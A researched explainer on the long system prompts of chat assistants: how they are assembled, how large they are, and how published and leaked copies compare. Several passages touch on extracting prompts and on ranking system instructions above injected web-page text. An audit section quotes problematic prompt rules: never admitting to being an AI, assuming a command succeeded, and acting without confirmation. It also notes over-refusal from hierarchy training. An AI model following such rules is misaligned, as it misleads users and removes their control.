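# The Long System Prompts of Deployed Chat Assistants: What They Contain, How They Change and How Well Models Follow Them

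## What a system prompt is and why assistants have long ones

A system prompt is the text that the developer of a chat assistant places before a conversation to tell the model who it is, what tools it has and how to behave. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that continue a piece of text. Users do not normally see the system prompt. A company that builds a bot for one narrow task may need only a sentence or two, but general-purpose assistants have system prompts of several thousand words, with rules on subjects as varied as web searches, copyrighted text and the phrases a reply should not open with.

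Most developers keep their system prompts confidential, though outsiders have extracted and posted many of them. Anthropic publishes part of Claude's, and xAI keeps a public repository for Grok's. A US executive order on "woke AI" in federal agencies and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both treat system-level instructions as something to govern, according to *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), a review of 287 research papers alongside policy documents. Such rules make sense only if changing the text reliably changes the assistant's behaviour, and the reviewed papers disagree on whether it does.

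### What the model receives

Someone who opens an assistant and types a question sees one message on an otherwise empty screen. By the time that message reaches the model, the app has put a great deal of text in front of it. Here is a made-up case, far shorter than a real one:

> You are Pip, an assistant made by Larkspur. Today is 3 December 2026. Keep answers short, and do not open with praise. Tool: get_weather. Returns current conditions for one town. Use it when the user asks about the weather now; it has no forecasts. Requires: town (text). Stored facts about the user: lives in Leeds, cycles to work. Do I need a coat this morning?

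The user typed only the last sentence, the question. The first three sentences are the developer's general instructions. The next part is a tool definition, which describes a function the model may call (here a weather lookup) and how to call it. The part after that contains facts the app has stored about this user from earlier conversations. Models process text in tokens, units of about four characters of English, so the whole passage is roughly ninety tokens and the question is about eight.

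The example runs everything together because the model receives it that way; the speech bubbles on the screen are for the user's convenience. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library of language-model software, describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". The software joins the pieces and puts special markers between them, such as one that opens the user's turn, and adds one at the very end that opens the assistant's reply. The model continues the sequence from there. Without that last marker, it may carry on with the user's message instead of answering it. In one of Hugging Face's examples, a one-line system message asks for a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate, the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, and the model explains in pirate dialect that helicopters are not food.

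The order of the pieces varies between companies. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, when a developer gives Claude tools, Anthropic's software combines the tool definitions, the tool settings and any text the developer has written into a single system prompt. A 2025 version of that guidance, *Choosing a model*, prints the template, which puts the tool definitions before the developer's text.

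In the weather example, the model would probably first output a call to get_weather with "Leeds" filled in. The app would run the lookup, add the result to the end of the sequence and send the whole sequence back to the model, which could then answer. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes the same exchange for San Francisco. The model retains nothing between requests, so the app has to send the system prompt and the whole conversation again with every new message, as Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide describes for Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

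All of this, including the system prompt, has to fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Current Claude models have a window of one million tokens, so even a very long system prompt takes up a small part of it. But Anthropic's *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows.

### The same model in an app and through an API

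Other companies reach these models through an application programming interface, or API, which lets their own software send text to the model and get text back. Anthropic notes in *System Prompts*, the page where it publishes its prompts, that the app's system prompt does not apply to the API. In the Claude app, the model can give today's date because the prompt contains it, and it formats code snippets consistently partly because the prompt includes an instruction to do so. Through the API, the same model lacks today's date unless the calling software supplies it, and its formatting depends on its training and on what the other company has written.

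Some differences matter more. In *Anthropic Release Notes*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted that the prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet told the model to respond as if it were completely face blind and never to identify a person from a photograph. The API lacked this instruction, and he wondered whether the model might do more with faces when developers used it there.

You can't measure the effect of a system prompt just by comparing the app with the API. The app adds tools and stored facts as well as instructions, and it also has monitoring and other layers that are unrelated to the prompt. The API isn't entirely free of the company's text either. When a developer supplies even one tool, Anthropic adds a short prompt, which is 286 tokens long on Claude Opus 5.5.

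### Text and training

The habits a model keeps without its system prompt come from training. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text so that it can plausibly continue any document. Post-training then shapes how it behaves and follows instructions. Much of this second stage uses conversations laid out with the same markers that the app will later insert. System prompts depend on post-training because the first stage does not specifically train a model to treat text such as "keep answers short" as an instruction.

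So a developer who dislikes something an assistant does has two places to intervene. An edited prompt can go live within hours, and Anthropic's archive shows the prompt for Claude Opus 4 changing on 31 July 2025 and again on 5 August. Neumann and colleagues note that providers often use such edits as reactive fixes. A lawyer or journalist who obtains the prompt can also read what the developer asked for, though several papers in Neumann and colleagues' review caution that reading an instruction is a poor guide to its effect. The drawback is that every rule takes up tokens in every conversation, including the great majority where it is irrelevant.

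Training, by contrast, is slow and the developer pays for it up front, but afterwards the behaviour needs no tokens in the prompt and is present wherever the model is used, including through the API. Training changes billions of numbers in the model and produces no text that an outsider could read. The nearest substitute is a public statement of intent such as OpenAI's Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", says it usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the present, and acknowledges that training can lag behind the text or teach something that contradicts it.

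As models improve, training can replace some instructions in the system prompt. Earlier Claude prompts included a line saying that Donald Trump was president, because the model would otherwise deny it. Willison noticed that the line was gone from the prompt for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge ran to January 2026. Training has also replaced some instructions about reasoning. The July 2024 prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet told the model to think through math problems step by step before answering. OpenAI once gave its models similar advice in the Model Spec, and reports that they now learn to do this during training.

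Post-training also teaches a model which instructions to follow when they conflict. The model receives the system prompt, the user's message and the text of any web page it looks up in one stream, and a web page may contain instructions planted by a stranger. An instruction hierarchy is the order of precedence a model is trained to give to instructions from the company, the developer, the user and other text. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a paper from OpenAI, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed ranking system messages above user messages and user messages above third-party content. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on made-up conflicts in which the correct answer was usually the one the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranking instruction. The model also learned to follow lower-ranking instructions that were compatible with higher-ranking ones, such as a user's request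 that a car salesman bot speak Spanish. Its resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, but it also refused some harmless requests. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), research now usually ranks system messages first, then user messages, then tool output.

### Why the prompts of assistants are long

Developers often write long system prompts for multi-purpose assistants, even though every token adds to the cost. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of how users regard system prompts, gathered over a thousand of them and found that official prompts for multi-purpose systems often run to hundreds of lines, while those for single-purpose bots are typically brief. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026), based mostly on leaked copies, reports a mean of 5,630 words for chat assistants and 1,368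 for narrow or embedded ones.

Assistants have long system prompts partly because they handle many kinds of request. A bot that labels product reviews needs one rule, but an assistant needs guidance on tax questions, poems and medical worries. Tools probably add more length. Anthropic tells developers that detailed descriptions are by far the most important factor in how well a model uses its tools. It recommends at least three or four sentences per tool, covering what the tool does, when to use it, when not to, and what each input means. For an assistant with search, file handling, image generation and memory, these descriptions can fill many pages. Patsakis and colleagues used a rough automatic classification to estimate that tools and the procedures around them take up about 58% of the words across all the kinds of prompt they collected.

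Some instructions in a system prompt correct faults in the model's behavior. Willison (2025) compares system prompts to warning signs, each of which hints that somebody once did something stupid, and suggests that readers can often treat them as a list of things the model did before the developer told it not to. A developer who adds a sentence for every fault and seldom removes one will end up with a long prompt.

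Prompt caching has made long system prompts much cheaper to use. Because every conversation in an app begins with much the same text, the company can process that text once and reuse the result. On Claude Fable 5.2, going by the prices in Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page for API customers, a token read from the cache costs one-fortieth as much as a token processed afresh. The stored result lasts five minutes by default, and each use renews it. Reuse requires an exact match from the first token onwards, so after a change near the top, the model has to process everything that follows again. This is a good reason to put the fixed rules first and the facts about a particular user last, and to keep the exact time of day out of the opening lines. Caching reduces cost and waiting time, but the text still fills the same share of the context window, and the model still has to follow it.

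### From a few lines to a public archive

The system prompts of 2023 were short, and not every chat model supported one. An early edition of Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* mentions the system role as something that "some models" also support. As late as April 2024, the sample system messages in the paper by Wallace and colleagues ran to a few sentences at most, though these were illustrations, not prompts from live products. Companies generally treated their real prompts as trade secrets. An early exception came in March 2024, when Amanda Askell of Anthropic posted the prompt for Claude 3 on X and explained it piece by piece. On 26 August 2024, her colleague Alex Albert announced that Anthropic would log changes to the default prompts of its website and mobile apps. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* reproduces his post.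 The first entries were dated 12 July 2024 and covered Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI had not disclosed its own prompts at that point, as The Decoder's *Anthropic reveals some of Claude's secret sauce* reported. Anthropic's archive has since grown to seventeen models, with entries up to July 2026, but it leaves out the tool descriptions.

Those first entries show how people write such texts. In the prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic told the model to skip filler such as "Certainly!", "Of course!" and "Absolutely!", and in the next sentence told it not to start a reply with "Certainly" in any form. Anthropic did not explain the repetition, but most likely someone tried the general rule, saw replies that still began with "Certainly", and added the second rule.

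This is prompt engineering, which OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide defines as writing effective instructions so that a model consistently produces what the developer requires. The guide calls it "a mix of art and science", because the same prompt can produce different output from one run to the next. Neumann and colleagues found researchers describing it similarly, as a craft that people learn by experience and check by trial and error. The system prompt of a big assistant has to serve millions of people who want different things, and a sentence that fixes a fault in one kind of conversation can cause a fault in another. Some of these faults appear only after release, since no test set covers everything that users will type. OpenAI also warns that two versions of the same model may respond differently to identical wording, and it advises developers to build tests and run them whenever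 they change the prompt or the model.

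## Where the texts come from and how far they can be trusted

The available texts of system prompts come from three sources. Some developers publish the prompts of their chat assistants. Others release the source code of a coding agent, which includes its prompt. The rest are leaked prompts, which are copies that outsiders have obtained and posted and that the developer has not confirmed. OpenAI and Google publish no prompts for ChatGPT or Gemini, so much of what people believe about those two is based on texts of uncertain origin.

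### Published prompts

Anthropic dates every entry in its archive and bolds the new wording when it revises the prompt of a model already in use. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) regrets that the archive omits two of the company's agents, Claude Code and Cowork.

Willison also came across a way to check that the app uses the published text. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison typed in the parent's request, the app replied in almost the same words and drew the axolotl. The match is very unlikely to be chance, though training on the same example would also have produced it.

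The missing tool definitions are a bigger gap. In April 2026 Claude gave Willison a list of 23 tools, including ones for web search, file editing, maps, recipes and sports results. The archive lacks the descriptions of these tools. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) calls these descriptions arguably more important than the published text for people who want to get the most out of the app.

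xAI started publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It did so after two unauthorised changes to the live prompt, the second of which led Grok to make racially charged statements. This account comes from the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a company-by-company comparison by a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety. By November 2025 the repository held prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the Grok bot on X and a feature called Grok Explain. It also held the text that xAI puts in front of the conversation when other companies use Grok through the API, which Anthropic's archive does not cover for Claude.

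In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute counted two companies that published the prompts of their chat systems, Anthropic and xAI. It found no disclosure for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish such prompts. Taken literally, this was wrong, and he knew xAI's repository well, having written about it in July 2025.

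His claim holds up better if it means that only Anthropic has kept publishing. In September 2026, xAI's list of its repositories showed updates to six of them within the previous six weeks, but none to the Grok prompts since 18 November 2025. xAI more likely stopped posting the prompts than left them unchanged for ten months, since *Who Controls the Conversation?* records that the company edited one of them on three separate days in a single week of July 2025.

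Even while xAI was updating the repository, it did not always match the live product. After Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, an official explanation attributed the posts to prompt text about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison found that this text was absent from the history of the published prompts. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison urged it to update the repository automatically whenever a new prompt went live. A published prompt is the developer's own text, but readers have to take the developer's word that the model receives the same text.

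Regulators may see more than the public does. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the European Union's code of practice asks companies to include the system prompt in a report on each model, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed the code.

### Open-source agents

OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's prompt private but publishes the one for Codex, its coding agent. It describes the command-line version of Codex as fully open-source and suggests that developers building their own agents start from its standard prompt. The Codex instructions for GPT-5.5 that Willison quoted in April 2026 were therefore known to be authentic.

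xAI followed in July 2026 with Grok Build, its own coding agent, the day after a backlash over the program's habit of uploading users' files to xAI's storage on Google Cloud. The release includes a main prompt and a second one for subagents, which are further copies of the model that take on parts of a job. Willison noticed that the subagent prompt forbids the model to reveal its contents, while the main prompt has no such rule. Both are now public anyway. xAI released the code in one batch with no earlier versions, so nobody can trace how the prompts developed.

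Open-source code fills some of the gaps in published chat prompts, because it includes the tools and shows how the program assembles the prompt. It does not show what the company's servers add after the text leaves the user's computer, such as the prefix xAI adds for API users. Readers also cannot work out ChatGPT's prompt from the one for Codex, which needs rules about files and commands, because ChatGPT has to handle many other tasks.

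### Collections of leaked prompts

Volunteers gather leaked prompts in public collections on GitHub. In June and July 2026, Patsakis and colleagues merged four of these, including CL4R1T4S and system_prompts_leaks. The result was 407 files from 62 companies, or 370 distinct documents after allowing for near-duplicates. One collection supplied more than half of the files. Only 31 of the 407 are official texts, all from Anthropic's archive, which one of the collections had copied.

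OpenAI accounts for 113 files and Anthropic for 97, so any average over the whole set reflects those two companies far more than the other sixty. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited the prompts of 88 AI products, drawn from six collections, three of which Patsakis and colleagues also used. Any agreement between the two studies may therefore be partly due to shared files.

Lin and colleagues warn of a further bias. These collections contain only prompts that somebody wanted and managed to get, so they probably include too many products that are popular with technical users or easy to extract prompts from, and too few whose prompts are well protected. The 88 products include 25 coding assistants but only 5 tools for search and research. People who like taking software apart are presumably more interested in a new coding agent than in a housing association's chatbot.

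A leaked file may also lack information needed to interpret it, such as when someone captured it and which features were on at the time. Patsakis and colleagues say they could not verify that the leaked files were accurate, complete or correctly dated, and they treat their results as descriptions of the documents, not of company policy.

Some leaks are much easier to trust than others. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that in August 2025 Grok's website exposed the prompts for several of its personas, including a conspiracy theorist and a romantic anime character named Ani. Because the text came from the company's site, nobody had to rely on a chatbot's account of its own instructions.

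### Five Claude prompts, published and leaked

A few Claude models have both an official prompt and a leaked copy, so the two can be checked against each other. Patsakis and colleagues compared five such pairs. They split each published prompt into overlapping five-word runs and looked for each run in the leaked file. The second column gives the share of runs found word for word.

| Model | Published text found in the leaked copy | Leaked (words) | Published (words) | Ratio |
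|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 94% | 24,784 | 3,344 | 7.4 |
| Fable 5 | 88% | 17,501 | 2,677 | 6.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 86% | 14,190 | 2,819 | 5.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 76% | 21,177 | 3,678 | 5.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 23,425 | 2,882 | 8.1 |
| Mean | 76% | 20,215 | 3,080 | 6.6 |

Four of the leaked copies contain most of the published text. The test is strict because changing one word breaks all five of the five-word runs that include it. If one word in twenty differed, a quarter of the runs would fail to match. So the 76% for Opus 4.7 could mean that the leaked copy has all of the published text with small differences throughout, or that about a quarter of the text is missing. The figure for Sonnet 4.6 is only 38%. Patsakis and colleagues flag that pair as an outlier but don't explain it. The leaked file could come from a different date, or someone could have reworded or garbled it.

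The published and leaked prompts also differ greatly in how much space they give each subject. Patsakis and colleagues sorted the prompts paragraph by paragraph with a simple program that looks for typical vocabulary. In the published prompts, safety policy makes up 34.5% of the words on average and tools 17.1%. In the leaked copies, tools make up 57.2% and safety policy 8.9%. Someone who read only the official text would therefore think Claude's prompt was mainly about safety, although the leaked copy reads mainly as a manual for tools.

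By these averages, the leaked copies contain more safety policy than the published prompts, roughly 1,800 words compared with 1,100. Safety makes up a much smaller share of the leaked copies because they also have more than 11,000 words about tools, compared with about 500 in the published prompts. The sorting program is crude. In a trial on 48 passages, it put 35 in the right category, including only four of the six about tools and four of the six about safety. But the gap between 17% and 57% is too wide to be explained by a moderate number of errors.

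These pairs are good evidence that the leaked copies contain Claude's core prompt. They also support the published text, since people outside the company recovered most of the same words. They don't authenticate the other 17,000 words in a typical leaked copy, because there is no official text to compare those with. Still, a large block of tool text there is unsurprising, given how much detail Anthropic recommends for tool definitions.

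All five pairs come from one company. None of the other developers in the four collections has a comparable archive, so we can only guess whether leaked copies of ChatGPT's prompt are equally accurate.

### Why one product has no single prompt

The published prompt for Fable 5 told Claude to stay polite with abusive users and allowed it to end the conversation after one warning. In the published prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced this with advice to be steady, honest and helpful without grovelling, and the prompt no longer mentions the tool for ending conversations. A reader who compared the two versions would conclude that Anthropic had taken the tool away. Willison had another company's model summarise the changes, and it similarly described the new advice as replacing the old procedure.

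In September 2026 Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, and the model described the current rules. If a user asks to end the chat, Claude first confirms that the user understands this is permanent. If a user is persistently abusive, Claude tries several times to redirect the conversation, then gives a clear warning, and ends the chat only if the abuse continues. When asked where these rules came from, the model answered that its core prompt is followed by blocks for whichever features and tools are enabled in the session. It listed blocks for memory, past chats, web search and file creation, and a separate block for the rules on ending conversations.

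This description comes from the model's output, and Anthropic has not published the block. But the model was not just repeating the earlier published prompt, because the rules in its output include several attempts to redirect, where Fable 5 had a single warning. Willison concluded that important parts of the system prompt remain unpublished.

xAI's repository shows the same kind of assembly from the developer's side. Its files are templates, with instructions to the software mixed in among the instructions to the model. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a post on a Chinese developer site, reproduces the one for Grok 3. The line about searching the web and X appears unless search is off, and the lines about remembering earlier conversations appear only if memory is on. Two such switches already produce four versions of the prompt. Ten independent ones would produce 1,024, before the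 software adds the date or anything about the user.

The text can also grow during a conversation. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 instructs the model to search for more tools before concluding that it lacks an ability, because the app may not load some tools until they are needed. Two people who capture the prompt on the same day can therefore get different but accurate texts.

### Invented, disputed and mismatched copies

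A language model asked for its system prompt may make up a plausible one. Lin and colleagues contacted the maintainers of the collections they used, who said they repeat the extraction in separate chats to see whether the same text comes back. The maintainers also consider whether the text is consistent and makes sense for the product.

Extracting the same text in several chats suggests that the model didn't improvise it, because an improvised prompt would tend to change from one chat to the next. But it doesn't prove that the text is in the prompt. In 2025 Richard Weiss extracted a document of about 14,000 tokens on Claude's character and values from Claude Opus 4.5. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic confirmed the document was authentic, but it was a training text that the model had largely memorised, not part of its system prompt. The episode gives some reason to trust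 extraction, since the text was real, but it also shows that a model can accurately repeat a document that isn't in its prompt.

A model that can search the web may also return a prompt it found there instead of its own. In July 2025 someone obtained what looked like the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, the version on xAI's most expensive plan. Willison pointed out that the model might have found the prompt of ordinary Grok 4, which was already public. This becomes more likely as people post more prompts. The same possibility slightly weakens the evidence from the five Claude pairs, because those models could have copied the published text from Anthropic's archive.

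The best-known dispute over a leak concerns GPT-5. In August 2025 a Reddit user posted what they called the verbatim system prompt, a day after the text had appeared on GitHub. It listed the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2024 and included an instruction to avoid phrases such as "would you like me to". According to TechBriefly, users of the programmers' forum Hacker News questioned whether anyone could reproduce the text, and some suggested it might be a decoy. TechBriefly added that OpenAI had described GPT-5 as a system that routes requests. This is weak evidence against the leak, since a company can route requests between models and still give each its own long prompt. OpenAI did not confirm the text.

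Agreement between collections is the main reply to such doubts, since separate volunteers are unlikely to invent the same thousands of words. For each of their 88 prompts, Lin and colleagues looked for the same product in the other five collections and found a match for 50. Of these, 22 overlapped by more than 70%, 12 by more than 90%, and 8 were practically identical.

The collections' maintainers could, however, have copied the texts from each other. Lin and colleagues call the collections independently maintained, but that doesn't mean the texts were independently extracted. Copying explains two files that match to the last comma at least as well as separate captures do. The researchers also treat high overlap as evidence of authenticity without counting low overlap against it. Their two GPT-5 files overlap by only 26.1%, which they attribute to different capture dates and tool settings.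 They may well be right, but whether the GPT-5 files are authentic remains an open question.

Differences in file length can explain many of the low scores without either text being inaccurate. Lin and colleagues calculate overlap as twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of both files, so a difference in length lowers the highest possible score. Their copy of the Opus 4.6 prompt has 102,000 characters, while another collection's copy has 237,000, including the full technical specifications of the tools. Even if the longer file contained all of the shorter one, the overlap would be only about 60%.

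The same thing may have happened with Opus 5. Outsiders posted two copies of its prompt in July 2026, one with 135,027 characters and the other with about 200,000, a difference of roughly 16,000 tokens. Fuller tool definitions or a session with more features switched on could account for the whole difference. The shorter copy could also be incomplete, or the longer one could contain invented passages, and the lengths alone don't show which. Anthropic's published Opus 5 prompt could be used to check only the core text that the archive covers.

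Many leaked prompts have no second copy to compare them with. In the study by Lin and colleagues, 38 of the 88 prompts appear in only one collection, so readers have to rely on the maintainers' checks to judge whether they are authentic. Patsakis and colleagues, who required a much closer match, found no duplicate in another collection for 341 of their 407 files.

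## How long the prompts are and what they contain

The broadest measurements of prompt length come from the 407 files that Patsakis and colleagues collected. One person sorted the files into six types of product. The table gives the average length for each type and the standard deviation, which measures how much lengths vary around that average. The last column is calculated from the file counts and the averages.

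| Type of product | Files | Mean words | Standard deviation | Share of all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 155 | 5,630 | 7,114 | 53% |
| Coding agent | 108 | 3,878 | 4,975 | 25% |
| App builder | 18 | 7,153 | 12,219 | 8% |
| Narrow or embedded assistant | 99 | 1,368 | 2,218 | 8% |
| Autonomous agent | 22 | 4,590 | 6,906 | 6% |
| Search or research assistant | 5 | 989 | 345 | under 1% |

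In every type except the last, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. Word counts can't be negative, so this happens only when a few very long files pull up the average of many shorter ones. Leaked copies of recent Claude prompts run to about 20,000 words, and the one for Anthropic's Cowork agent to 34,900. A typical chat assistant's prompt is therefore probably much shorter than 5,630 words.

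App builders, which turn a description into a working app, have the highest mean length, but there are only 18 files, so a couple of very long ones could account for it. Some of the files counted as narrow assistants are fragments that a chat product adds to its main prompt, such as a variant for voice mode or a policy on images, so the figure for that group isn't based only on whole prompts.

Published prompts are shorter. *Who Controls the Conversation?* measured an average of 11,714 characters for Anthropic's and 3,212 for xAI's in July 2025. Prompts have grown quickly since the first assistants. Lin and colleagues put the average at about 9,000 characters in 2024 and over 30,000 by late 2025, though they compared different products at each date.

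### What the words are for

Patsakis and colleagues categorized the text in the files with the same keyword program they ran on the five pairs of published and leaked Claude prompts. The program counts all the words in a paragraph towards the one category that fits the paragraph best, even if one of its sentences is about something else.

Tools and the procedures around them made up 58.0% of the words. Formatting and style made up 12.4%, memory and context 7.4%, safety policy 5.4%, identity and persona 2.9%, and legal matters 2.1%. Only 0.2% was about resisting instructions planted in outside text. The remaining 11.7% was in a catch-all category.

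For chat assistants, 58% is probably too high an estimate of how much of the text is about tools. Coding agents and autonomous agents together supply about 31% of the words in the collection, and more than 80% of their text is about tools. The average for the other four types is therefore at most about 48%. Chat assistants account for three quarters of the words in those four types, so probably about half of their text is about tools.

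The program also mislabelled 27% of the 48 passages in the trial, and only four of the six it labelled as tools belonged there. If that rate held for the whole collection, only about 39% of the words would belong under tools, which would still be the largest category. But six passages are far too few to estimate the rate reliably, and the check doesn't count tool text that the program put in other categories. Patsakis and colleagues also scored the sample automatically, without independent human coders.

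Patsakis and colleagues found some support in a test that doesn't depend on the program. A standard readability tool classed about 30% of the words in short prompts as difficult, but only about 15% in the longest. They take this to mean that the extra length is mostly plain, repetitive text about tools. That seems likely, although a long list of formatting rules would also lower the percentage.

Patsakis and colleagues also found 4,725 lines in the prompts with emphatic markers such as CRITICAL, NEVER or DO NOT. Of these, 639 were about tools, 478 about file editing and code safety, 468 about formatting, 229 about accuracy and 56 about harmful content. Emphatic lines about tools outnumber those about harmful content by 11.4 to 1. The researchers conclude that the strictest language protects the product's operation.

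I would be wary of that ratio

 because so much of the material falls outside it. The nine categories that Patsakis and colleagues list add up to 2,434 lines, and some lines count more than once, so nearly half of the emphatic lines fit none of them. A rule can also be absolute without a marker. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, picks out a new line telling Claude never to agree that self-harm works or helps, even when the user says it does. The line is worded as a plain statement of what Claude "does not" do, with none of the listed markers.

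### A taxonomy made by hand

The researchers behind *Who Controls the Conversation?* started by reading. They annotated 41 prompts line by line: 9 from Anthropic, 4 from xAI, 17 templates from Microsoft's Azure documentation and 11 from open-source projects. This gave them 51 codes, which they grouped into seven themes under three questions:

- What is it? Identity and capability; values and principles.
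- What does it do? Control of behaviour; communication style.
- What frames it? Ethical and legal boundaries; the setting in which it runs; the quality of its information.

They then used a clustering tool built on a language model to draw 240 narrower concepts from a larger set of 1,309 prompts, and regrouped these concepts into seven final topics: role and identity, capabilities, communication style, safety and compliance, deployment and operation, values and principles, and response quality.

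Tools are not a separate topic here but come under deployment and, to some extent, capabilities. One reason is that the researchers read Anthropic's published prompts, which leave out the tool definitions, and the Azure templates, which average 616 characters and are too short to include any.

The categories used by Patsakis and colleagues have the opposite gap, since none covers values or response quality. An instruction to stay objective on political questions would have to go under safety, style or the catch-all category. Some of the difference between the two teams' findings therefore comes from the categories they chose.

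All seven topics appeared in both general-purpose and single-purpose prompts. Role and identity took up more than 40% of the passages in the single-purpose prompts, compared with a little over 25% in the general ones. Deployment and operation appeared in over 40% of the general prompts and over 20% of the single-purpose ones. A bot that teaches beginners German, for example, needs a description of its role as a teacher more than it needs operating instructions. Most of the prompts in the full set are for small bots, since 1,107 of the 1,309 are for custom versions of ChatGPT.

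### Prompts judged by users' interests

Lin and colleagues examined whether the instructions serve the product's users. Their audit, AISPA, covers eight subjects: openness about being an AI, truthfulness, privacy, safe use of tools, respect for the user's choices, handling of unsafe requests, prevention of harm, and fairness. Each relevant instruction counts as protective if it helps users and problematic if it works against them.

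The audit excludes instructions that the product could not function without, which Lin and colleagues call core logic. An instruction to save preferences with the memory tool is core logic, but a ban on saving private information can be audited. The audit therefore leaves out most of the tool text that dominates the word counts.

Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the first set of labels, six trained annotators screened them, and three experts made the final decisions. All three experts had to agree before a label of problematic was applied. The process produced 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones on 1,818 passages. The paper's abstract gives a different total, 3,249 instructions, with no explanation of the difference.

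Of the 88 products, 87 had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 covered all eight subjects, and 14 of those 21 were general-purpose chatbots. Having at least one is a low bar, since the examples of protective instructions include "Do what has been asked; nothing more, nothing less", which many developers would write just to make their product usable.

Thirty-four products, or 38.6%, had at least one problematic instruction. One prompt tells the model never to say that it is an AI language model. Another, for a tool that runs commands, tells the model to assume a command succeeded if the expected output doesn't appear. The most common problem, found in 18.2% of products, concerned users' control, and many of these cases were agents told to carry out their plans without first asking for confirmation.

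Only around 60% of the products had instructions to protect against unsafe requests. Lin and colleagues regard this as a gap in defences. They may be right about some products, but a developer can also rely on the model's training or a separate filter, and neither would appear in the prompt.

Anthropic ranked first, with an average of 62.3 protective instructions per product and 0.1 problematic ones. Venice was the only company with more problematic instructions than protective ones, 3.0 against 2.0. These are raw counts, so they favour companies with long prompts, and Anthropic's are among the longest. The average number of protective instructions rose from 15.0 in 2024 to 38.4 in late 2025, but the prompts grew faster, so the number per thousand characters fell from roughly 1.7 to 1.3. A Claude model made the first pass in the audit, which is a possible source of bias in Anthropic's favour,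 even though people checked its work.

The experts classed another 29 passages, from 15 products, as risky but not clearly wrong. One prompt tells the assistant to act as a friend and never suggest ending the conversation. Others let users turn off the default behaviour, which gives users more control but also lets them bypass the safeguards.

### Three leaked Fable prompts

Some of the longest reported prompts are leaked copies for Anthropic's Fable models, and their lengths seem to show rapid growth in 2026. The copy for Fable 5 had about 120,000 characters and 18 tools, according to 新智元's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet. This fits the 17,501 words that Patsakis and colleagues counted in their copy, which works out to just under seven characters a word.

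新智元's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026) reports that the September copy of the Fable 5.1 prompt had more than 275,000 characters and 46 tools. The copy came from Pliny the Liberator, the pseudonymous hacker behind the CL4R1T4S collection. *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak*, a blog post from the security company Penligent, gives the file size as 269 KB, which is consistent with that character count. In November, Pliny posted a copy of the Fable 5.2 prompt with 953,659 characters and 128 tools. Anthropic's published prompt for that model has 31,881 characters, about 3% as many.

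The three copies may not belong in one series. The contents of the Fable 5.1 file fit the Claude app, including memory, web search, and tools for showing charts and lists of places in the chat. But 新智元 reports that Pliny extracted the Fable 5.2 text from Claude Code, a different product. Even that is uncertain, because the file has instructions for booking a restaurant by phone and renewing a prescription from a photo of the bottle. These would be strange in a coding agent's prompt and would better suit a general agent such as Cowork.

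The published prompts, which are all for the app, grew 18% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, from about 27,000 characters to 31,881, while the leaked copies became three and a half times as long. If the leaked copies came from different products, that would explain much of the difference.

In the Fable 5.2 file, about 196,000 characters cover core behaviour, memory and safety, 330,000 describe the tools, and 428,000 belong to 44 skill manuals, which are step-by-step guides to particular jobs. The manuals may load only when needed, since an app has little reason to load a guide to expense claims before someone asks for help with one. If so, the model starts an ordinary conversation with about 526,000 characters, still nearly twice the length of the Fable 5.1 copy. A single tool for building small web apps takes up 37,794 characters, more than the whole published prompt.

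### What a long prompt costs

At four characters per token, the 275,000 characters of the Fable 5.1 copy come to about 69,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, or $0.25 per million for cached text. Processing the prompt without the cache costs about $0.69, and reading it from the cache costs $0.017. Storing it in the cache for five minutes costs $12.50 per million tokens, or $0.86, so caching saves money by the second request.

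If a model runs ten searches one after another before it answers, it processes the prompt eleven times. This costs $7.56 without caching, or about $0.19 if the prompt is already in the cache.

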